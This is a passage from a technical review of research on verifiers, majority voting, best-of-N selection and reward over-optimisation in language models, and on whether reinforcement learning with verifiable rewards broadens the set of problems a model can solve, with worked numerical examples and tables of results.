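Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result. In a comparison of 17 models, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can hold because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5%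 of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

A verifier's error rates therefore need to be remeasured for each new model. With reward models, part of the problem is easy to correct. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared after he adjusted the acceptance threshold for each answer-generating model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

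Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong one a cost *c*, with zero for no program at all. For a single question, the formula gives an expected value of

$$\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)\left(\frac{a}{s} - c\left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\right).$$

The second bracket does not depend on *N*. It is positive only if the verifier's precision is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% when the penalty for a wrong program is four times the reward for a correct one. If computation is free, more attempts at any one question are therefore either always worthwhile or never worthwhile.

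A benchmark contains both easy and hard questions. The first few samples mostly solve the easy ones, for which passing programs tend to be correct. Later samples add passing programs mainly for hard questions, and a larger share of those programs are wrong. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one.

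These tests came from people who knew what the programs should do. For a new task, a model may have to write its own tests. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) compared several ways of choosing among five programs that Qwen3.6-35B had written for tasks in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The table combines 2,888 choices from three runs.

| Way of choosing | Correct | Wrong first programs replaced by correct ones | Correct first programs replaced by wrong ones |
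|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | – | – |
| Smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests supplied with the task | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
| Perfect choice | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The public tests classified 93% of the programs correctly, and the model-written tests only 53%. The model-written tests still did little harm, because they gave usable evidence for only about 36% of the choices and the system otherwise kept the first program. The model from the same family replaced many more incorrect programs with correct ones, but it also discarded 98 correct programs. Its overall accuracy was similar to that of the model-written tests, but a user who wants to avoid losing correct programs might prefer the tests.

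Selection also helps only when the candidates differ. On GPQA Diamond, all five answers were the same for 87.5% of questions, so even perfect selection would have improved accuracy by only 3 points. Using a model from the same family to choose lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Asking more judges

One possible remedy for a language model that judges poorly is to ask several times and follow the majority. Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight language models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A verifier with those error rates would have a ceiling of 24% on the invented question.

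A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. The success rate barely changed (−0.3 to +0.1 points). On GPQA, nine calls lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. This raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

More judge calls remove random errors but reinforce errors that most judges share. In one of Iyengar's theoretical examples, a model is correct 40% of the time. The judges always accept 90% of its correct answers and always reject the other 10%. Deceptive answers make up 60% of the wrong ones. Each call accepts a deceptive answer with probability 75% and any other wrong answer with probability 5%.

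A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, and the ceiling is 56%. With many calls, the majority vote accepts every deceptive answer and no other wrong ones. This means it accepts 60% of wrong answers and still 90% of correct ones, so the ceiling falls to 50%.

In general, a majority of *k* calls lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones:

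$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

where *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the majority accepts. On MATH-500, this was the case for 61% of questions. A third of all wrong answers there won the approval of at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had made mistakes independently at the average rate, about 15% would have.

A strong judge makes results harder to interpret, because it may improve them by solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving by giving the judge the same questions with and without the candidate answers. On Video-Holmes, a set of questions about videos, at least one of eight samples from Qwen3.5-27B was correct for 78.8% of questions, and a vote among the samples scored 58.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.0% when choosing among the candidates and about 54% without them, so both seeing the candidates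 and using a strong judge helped.

On another video benchmark, TempCompass, using a different judge to choose among candidates raised accuracy from 79.2% to 87.2%. The same judge scored about one point higher when it answered the questions without being given the candidates. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a better model rather than from selection, as with Ma and Zhang's more accurate helper models.

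### Choosing the highest score

A verifier that gives scores can do more than accept or reject. The system can return the output with the highest score, and its success then depends on how reliable the very highest scores are. Iyengar divides the scores into ranked groups *b* and writes the chance of success as

$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\pi_b,$$

where *R*ᵦ is the probability that one sample scores in group *b* or lower, and πᵦ is the share of correct outputs within group *b*. The term in brackets is the probability that the best of *N* scores falls in that group. As *N* grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest group, so the ceiling is the precision of the top scores alone.

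This can be better or worse than the average precision of all acceptable outputs. Suppose two verifiers give low, medium or high scores on the invented question. Both give a medium or high score to 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so both have a ceiling of 61% if the system picks at random among the outputs with those scores. They differ only in their high scores.

| Verifier | Correct outputs with a high score | Wrong outputs with a high score | Success, 10 samples | Success, 100 samples | Ceiling |
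|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1% | 62% | 84% | 84% |
| B | 5% | 2% | 52% | 34% | 31% |

With verifier B, taking more samples eventually makes the result worse. Ten samples rarely include a high-scoring output, so the system usually returns a medium-scoring one, and 65% of those are correct. A hundred samples usually include a high-scoring output, and most of those are wrong.

In Iyengar's data on software faults, choosing the highest-scoring attempt worked better than using any fixed threshold when there were at least two attempts. Other results varied with the subject.

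### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used a method called Weaver to combine the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges into one score in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, drops the least useful verifiers, and gives more weight to the accurate ones.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose a sample has a 15% chance of being correct, so the odds are 15 to 85. One verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by three. A second accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies them by four. If both approve, the odds become 180 to 85, or a 68% chance that the sample is correct.

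Measuring these error rates normally takes many outputs with known correctness. Weaver instead estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If *q* is the overall share of correct outputs, the probability that verifiers *i* and *j* both accept an output is

$$q\,T_i T_j + (1-q)\,F_i F_j,$$

where *T* and *F* are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that each verifier accepts. With many verifiers, there are more such pairs than unknown error rates, so a program can search for the rates that best fit the observed agreement. The method still needs known answers for about 1% of the questions to estimate *q*.

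Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered each question 100 times. The average covers MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of academic questions.

| Way of choosing | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Single reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Equal average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
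| Perfect choice | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the selection gap left by voting. Averaging ten reward models with equal weights did worse than voting, which suggests that the choice of verifiers and their weights matters more than their number.

There are two reasons to expect weaker results elsewhere. The calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the output is correct, and the errors of Iyengar's eight judges clearly were not. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a refinement that groups questions by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect outputs. A user without an answer key wouldn't know that ratio, so any gain from the refinement would not carry over to ordinary use.

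Iyengar tested Weaver's published scores on answers from an older Llama model. Choosing the answer with the highest score was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On a larger set of GPQA questions, it was correct on only about 43%, less than a single call to a random judge (46% to 49%). The two GPQA results show that a verifier's success on one set of questions is weak evidence about another. They do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different models and question sets.

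A verifier can also learn from the model's own correct and incorrect answers. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to generate the first model's reasoning from the question and the answer. The training made reasoning that led to correct answers more probable under the second model than reasoning that led to wrong ones. To choose among samples, the system gives the second model the question and each sample's answer, then measures the average log-probability per token of that sample's reasoning.

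On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, choosing with a verifier raised accuracy to 96.9%, from 75.3% with a vote. A probability from a model trained on known successes and failures can be a good guide to correctness, even though sequence probability is often a poor one. Countdown is an easy test, though, because the answer is an arithmetic expression that a short program could check perfectly.

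### Over-optimising a learned score

Verifier B's results got worse with more samples, which is an example of reward over-optimisation. This happens because the highest of many noisy scores is often too high by chance, the same cause that Dalal and colleagues proposed for beam search. With more candidates, the winning score keeps rising while the quality of the chosen output may fall.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this mathematically. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let *C* measure how rarely the model produces the outputs one would like it to give. For a target that always answers correctly, *C* is at least 1/*p*. Ignoring constant factors, they prove that, once *N* is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the target's true reward by at most

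$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as *N* grows, because good outputs become more likely to appear among the samples. The second rises because of over-optimisation. The chosen output usually comes from roughly the top 1/*N* of the scores, and the reward model's error there can be as large as √(*N*ε²) even when its average error is small.

For example, if the typical error ε is 0.01, the error at the top can reach 0.1 with 100 samples and 1, the whole range of the reward, with 10,000. A reward model that looks almost perfect on ordinary outputs may therefore be useless for choosing among thousands. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at about this rate, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

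They prove that any method relying on sampling and an imperfect reward model has a worst-case shortfall of at least a quarter of √(*C*ε²), however much computation it uses. If correct outputs have a probability of 1%, *C* is at least 100, and with a typical error of 0.1 the worst-case shortfall is at least 25 percentage points. This agrees with the success formula, in which rarer correct answers also require a more accurate verifier.

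Best-of-N can come close to this limit if *N* is well chosen and the model doesn't give any desirable output far less often than the target would. If it does, best-of-N can fall well short even with the best *N*. The best *N* also depends on the question, and a user usually can't know it.

Their alternative does not always choose the highest score. It sets a threshold λ, ignores outputs that score below it, and gives each remaining output a probability proportional to

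$$p(y \mid x) \times \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score. The setting β controls how cautious the method is, and the threshold follows from β because the probabilities must add up to one. A rare output with an extremely high score gets some advantage, but it is not certain to win. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as *N* grows. In tests on GSM8K, best-of-N first improved and then declined, while the cautious method kept its accuracy.

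This caution is a drawback when the aim is to find rare successes. The method gives little weight to any single improbable output because the reward model may have scored it wrongly. A very good solution therefore gets the same weight as a mistake that is equally rare and happens to have the same score, and only a more accurate verifier can distinguish the two.

### From formal proofs to research proposals

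Formal proofs are the most favourable case. Stroebl and colleagues call a proof checker an "oracle" verifier because it never accepts an invalid proof. This means *f* = 0, so the ceiling in the success formula is 100% for any *p* above zero. A model that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding one within about 30,000. If the checker timed out on half of the valid proofs, the search would need about twice as many attempts but could still succeed. The imperfect verifier in the earlier table would return a correct answer to an equally hard question less than 0.1% of the time, however many samples it checked.

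Research proposals are near the other extreme, because nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

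Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time on revised judgments they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

The best model in the August 2026 study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the models' ranking means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal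 and that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and no web search. The researchers and Fable 5 might both judge better with more time and information.

A judge at this level would find few of the rare good ideas. Suppose one of eight proposals is clearly the best and the judge compares them in a knockout tournament, so the best proposal has to win three comparisons. A judge that is right 60% of the time would choose it 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. A judge that is right 77% of the time would choose it 46% of the time. The figures for both judges are probably too high for real use, because Baig and colleagues had already removed the pairs that researchers found hardest to separate.

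## How reinforcement learning changes the probability of correct answers

Voting and verifiers leave the model unchanged, so a system has to find a rare correct answer again every time someone asks the question. Training can make that answer common. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the evaluator during training, on problems with an answer key or a test suite, and the trained model can then answer without the evaluator.

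### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

RLVR repeats a short loop:

1. The model draws a group of outputs for each prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. An automatic check gives each output a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that outputs that passed become more probable and outputs that failed become less probable.

GRPO, the standard algorithm, compares each output with the rest of its group. An output with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

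$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of eight outputs passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If four pass, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a strong push when it appears. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that prompt.

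| Success rate per sample | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Average number of groups until one has a success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

The invented question, which the model answers correctly 15% of the time, is easy to train on. Voting fails on it because a wrong answer is more common, but the reward depends on whether an answer matches the answer key, not on whether it agrees with the other samples. Training is much harder at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, where 99.92% of groups of eight samples contain only wrong answers.

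The problem lies in the sampling and not in the goal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers an ideal version of RLVR that averages over all possible outputs and has a penalty for moving away from the original model. It multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, e^β, and rescales the total to one. A success rate of *p* becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

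Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1,000 would raise a success rate of 15% to 99.4%, 1% to 91%, and 0.01% to 9%. Every success rate above zero would rise, so pass@k would rise for every *k*. (Power sampling, by contrast, favours outputs that are already probable, whether or not they are correct.) Real training uses only a few samples per prompt, and its results can be very different from these.

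### Crossing pass@k curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared pass@k curves before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Both versions of each model got the same sampling settings and the same prompts, which contained no worked examples. They drew 128 to 1,024 samples per problem.

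The RL-trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as the number of samples grew. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

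Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows how pass@1 and pass@256 changed under GRPO.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
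| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss of coverage (pass@256) came later. Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Coverage fell even on the problems used for training.

The average training problem got about 230 samples over the 450 updates. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one success in those samples would be 90%. If the rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 2%.

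RL did not always cause this loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). But none came close to making all the base model's rare successes reliable. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 41 to 45 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

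Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of RL-trained models was already present in their base models. They base this partly on which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

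They also took 16 outputs from each model for two AIME problems and measured the base model's perplexity on them. The RL-trained model's outputs had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own outputs, so they were quite predictable to the base model.

This test is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens, which can hide one very improbable step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and its decisive token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that token were certain instead, the solution's perplexity would be less than 1% lower, but the model would be 10,000 times more likely to produce it.

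Lucky guesses could also explain the base models' high scores at large *k*, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six (excluding one unclear case), and the RL-trained model for four of six.

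These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but what counts as "sound" is partly a matter of judgment. In one of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, gave a different result. It can teach a model solutions that the model would almost never sample itself. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k measured. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and RLVR does not. However, DeepSeek-R1 itself gained much of its ability from large-scale RLVR, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a strong teacher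 than for a limit on RL.

### How a rare correct answer disappears

When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not directly reward any wrong answer. Zhou argues that the damage comes from updates on easier prompts, which also change the model's behaviour on hard ones because all prompts share the same parameters. As the model becomes more confident in general, a rare correct answer can become still rarer before training has sampled and reinforced it.

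In Zhou's simplified version of this, training makes the model always right on a problem if the probability of a correct answer starts above a threshold, and always wrong if it starts below. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a benchmark has two problems, which the base model solves 20% and 1% of the time. Training raises pass@1 from 10.5% to 50% but lowers pass@256 from 96% to 50%, because the model no longer solves the harder problem even occasionally.

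The losses should therefore fall mostly on problems that a model solves rarely, but often enough for a correct answer to appear in a few hundred samples. Accuracy on easy problems should hold, and there is little accuracy to lose on problems the model almost never solves. The argument also implies that raising the temperature after training should not bring the lost answers back. Yue and colleagues had tested this by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 samples per prompt during training instead of 8 also improved pass@k at large *k*, as expected if the losses occur because training samples miss rare correct answers.

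Zhou's experiments add little independent support. The GRPO scores for one of the three training runs are identical to those published by Yue and colleagues at *k* = 1 and *k* = 256 on both benchmarks.

### A test with search agents

An agent that uses tools can build on what it finds, so the results for mathematics might not apply to it. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent has to find the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once, drawing more samples does not help much.

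Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced PASS@(*k*, *T*), the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds when each run has at most *T* rounds of tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions in two ways, with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning on expert examples. They tested it on three sets of 100 questions, with 64 runs per question.

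| Questions | Solved before training | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons needing two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Multi-step, where one search depends on another | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened the range of multi-step questions the agent could solve, but their evidence is five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Individual questions can also be gained or lost by chance. If two models each answer a question correctly 1% of the time, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them solves it within 64 runs. The mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, show this kind of variation, with three gained and three lost.

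The contrast between simple and multi-step questions is even weaker, because the gains and losses were identical. The finding that RL did better than supervised fine-tuning on the same data is better supported. On the multi-step questions, the RL-trained agent solved nine that the fine-tuned agent missed, and the reverse happened once.

RL also lowered the agent's pass@1 on multi-step questions, from 36.3% to 33.5%, while the average number of different search sequences in 64 runs rose from 40.1 to 45.5. Raising the temperature can also lower pass@1 and make the searches more varied. Zhai and colleagues used one temperature throughout, so their results can't rule out that the untrained agent would have gained as much at a higher one. They attribute the gain to a shift in probability between strategies the agent already had.

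### Coverage can move in either direction

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported both outcomes from one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and drew up to 1,024 samples per test problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found.

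On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and, by contrast, its pass@1,024 also rose, from 34% to 51%. Whether coverage rose or fell also depended on the model and the training data. On AIME 2025, it rose for one model and fell for the other. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change.

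Cheng and colleagues drew 16 outputs per question from Qwen before and after training and grouped them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's outputs used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 outputs. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

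One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that training changes how often the language model chooses a strategy, and that this change carries over to similar problems. The model then becomes able to solve problems that need the favoured strategy if it seldom chose that strategy before training, but it loses its rare successes on problems that need a different one.

Their theorem expresses this as conditions on success rates, assuming that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer. With 1,024 samples, coverage falls by more than 5 percentage points if the base model's success rate was above 0.36% on all but 2.5% of problems and training leaves only strategies that fail on at least 10% of problems. Coverage rises by more than 2.5 points if the base model's success rate was at most 0.024% on at least 10% of problems and training lifts the rate above 0.36% on all but 2.5%. In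 both cases, training only redistributes probability among strategies the model already had.

### Longer training, curricula and other remedies

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training cited by Cheng and colleagues, reports that longer RL can broaden coverage, mostly on tasks where the base model starts out weak. In Yue and colleagues' runs, coverage fell as training went on, so the length of training alone does not determine whether coverage grows. Evaluating with CoT-Pass@k, which requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, can also change which model scores higher, but the judges used for it often miss damaged reasoning.

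Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to remove the groups that contain only failures. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

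Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed on a problem in all 256 samples. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these at least once in 256 samples, but they no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved.

The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, so this isn't evidence about RL alone, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 15.2% on MATH500. If its outputs were too long for the token limit or in the wrong format, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish its answers and format them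 correctly.

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) change the training step. At regular intervals, they move the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the loss, compute the update there and apply it to the original parameters. This favours solutions whose performance changes little when the parameters change slightly. They report higher pass@256 in mathematics without lowering single-sample accuracy.

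### What pretraining has to provide

RLVR learns from successes that the model already produces, so its results depend heavily on the starting model. Developers usually track pretraining by cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. This average can hide a few outputs to which the model gives almost no probability.

In an invented example, each question has one correct output. Model A gives the correct output a probability of 10% on every question. Model B gives it almost 100% on nine out of ten questions and 0.01% on the rest.

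| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the correct outputs | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 90% |
| pass@100 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Groups of 8 with a success on the hardest question | 57% | 0.08% |

Model B has the lower loss and the better pass@1, but with RLVR, model A could learn something from every question, while model B would learn almost nothing from a tenth of them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that captures this difference:

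$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here π is a distribution that the model should cover, such as the training data or a source of correct answers, and π̂ is the model. Cov_*N* is the share of outputs from π that are at least *N* times less probable under the model than under π. Lower values are better, unlike when "coverage" refers to tasks solved. If π always gives the correct output, Cov₁₀₀ is zero for model A and 10% for model B.

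Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity determines how well best-of-N can work with a reliable reward. With about *N* samples, best-of-N's reward falls short of π's by an amount of the same order as Cov_*N*. They don't prove this for reinforcement learning, and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

They also prove that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the cross-entropy is poor. For example, suppose one outcome has a true probability of 0.1% and never appears in the training data. The best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Yet the model misses only 0.1% of cases, and Cov_*N* is 0.1% for every *N*.

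Their general theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data distribution exactly. The proof uses the fact that each training example whose probability a model underestimates by a factor of *N* adds at least log *N* to its loss relative to the true distribution, so a model with many such examples can't be the best fit. The resulting bound on Cov_*N* doesn't explicitly depend on text length, whereas the total error in cross-entropy can grow in proportion to it.

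In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's distance from the data distribution, measured by cross-entropy, shrank steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@*N* better when *N* was large. Outside such experiments, developers usually cannot calculate Cov_*N* because they do not know the true probabilities of their data. They can instead use pass@k on problems with known answers.

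### Complete solutions and component skills

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring, before training, whether complete solutions are in the model's effective support and whether the model can carry out each step when told what to do.

If a model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning (RL) can make them more common. If it can do the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine them, and there may be no successful attempts for RL to reinforce. If it can't do one of the steps, it probably needs other training before RL.

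Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 47215 into 72154, and G turns that into 02154. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same RL training. Each cell shows pass@64 before RL, then pass@1 after RL, on 150 new problems.

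| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 17.2% | 2.0% → 23.4% | 9.3% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 45.2% | 63.3% → 97.9% | 7.3% → 31.1% |
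| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3% → 98.8% | 98.7% → 98.9% | 53.3% → 86.8% |

Models trained on F and G could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a combined problem in 64 samples. RL then failed for both Qwen models. A hundred combined examples were enough for the models to produce some complete solutions, and RL made those solutions far more common.

Gemma learned to combine the operations without any such examples. According to its training logs, before RL it solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each. These few successes were enough because all the problems use the same procedure, so reinforcing it on one problem helps with the rest. The calculation for a single prompt with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore too pessimistic when many prompts share a method.

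Testing the steps separately was less informative. After training on F and 300 combined examples, the models got G right at most 1% of the time when it was tested alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills gives a better forecast than measuring complete solutions.

### How well pass@k forecasts the result of training

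In Qu's experiments, pass@64 before RL predicted well whether RL would work. All nine models that started above zero improved, and eight of the nine that started at zero stayed at zero. Models with a higher pass@64 before RL also nearly always had a higher pass@1 afterwards. Qu cites similar evidence from a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues, in which pass rates at large *k* predicted the results of RL much better than accuracy before RL did.

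Forecasting the level a model will reach is much harder. In all ten of Qu's successful cases, pass@1 after RL was higher than pass@64 before it. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the base model had a pass@256 of 69.1% on the Omni-MATH test problems, but pass@1 after training was only 28.3%. The base model's pass@k therefore underestimated the result in the first setting and greatly overestimated it in the second. The most likely reason is that Qu's string problems share one short procedure, while olympiad problems need many different ideas, so success on one olympiad problem helps less with the others.

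The choice of *k* also matters. A problem that the model solves once in 20 samples will soon produce successes during training, but one that it solves once in 10,000 will probably produce none unless training on other problems raises its success rate first. Successes at very large *k* are also more likely to be lucky guesses, which make the forecast too optimistic. Cheng and colleagues found that different training data can reverse the change in coverage, so measuring the base model alone isn't enough to determine what training will do.

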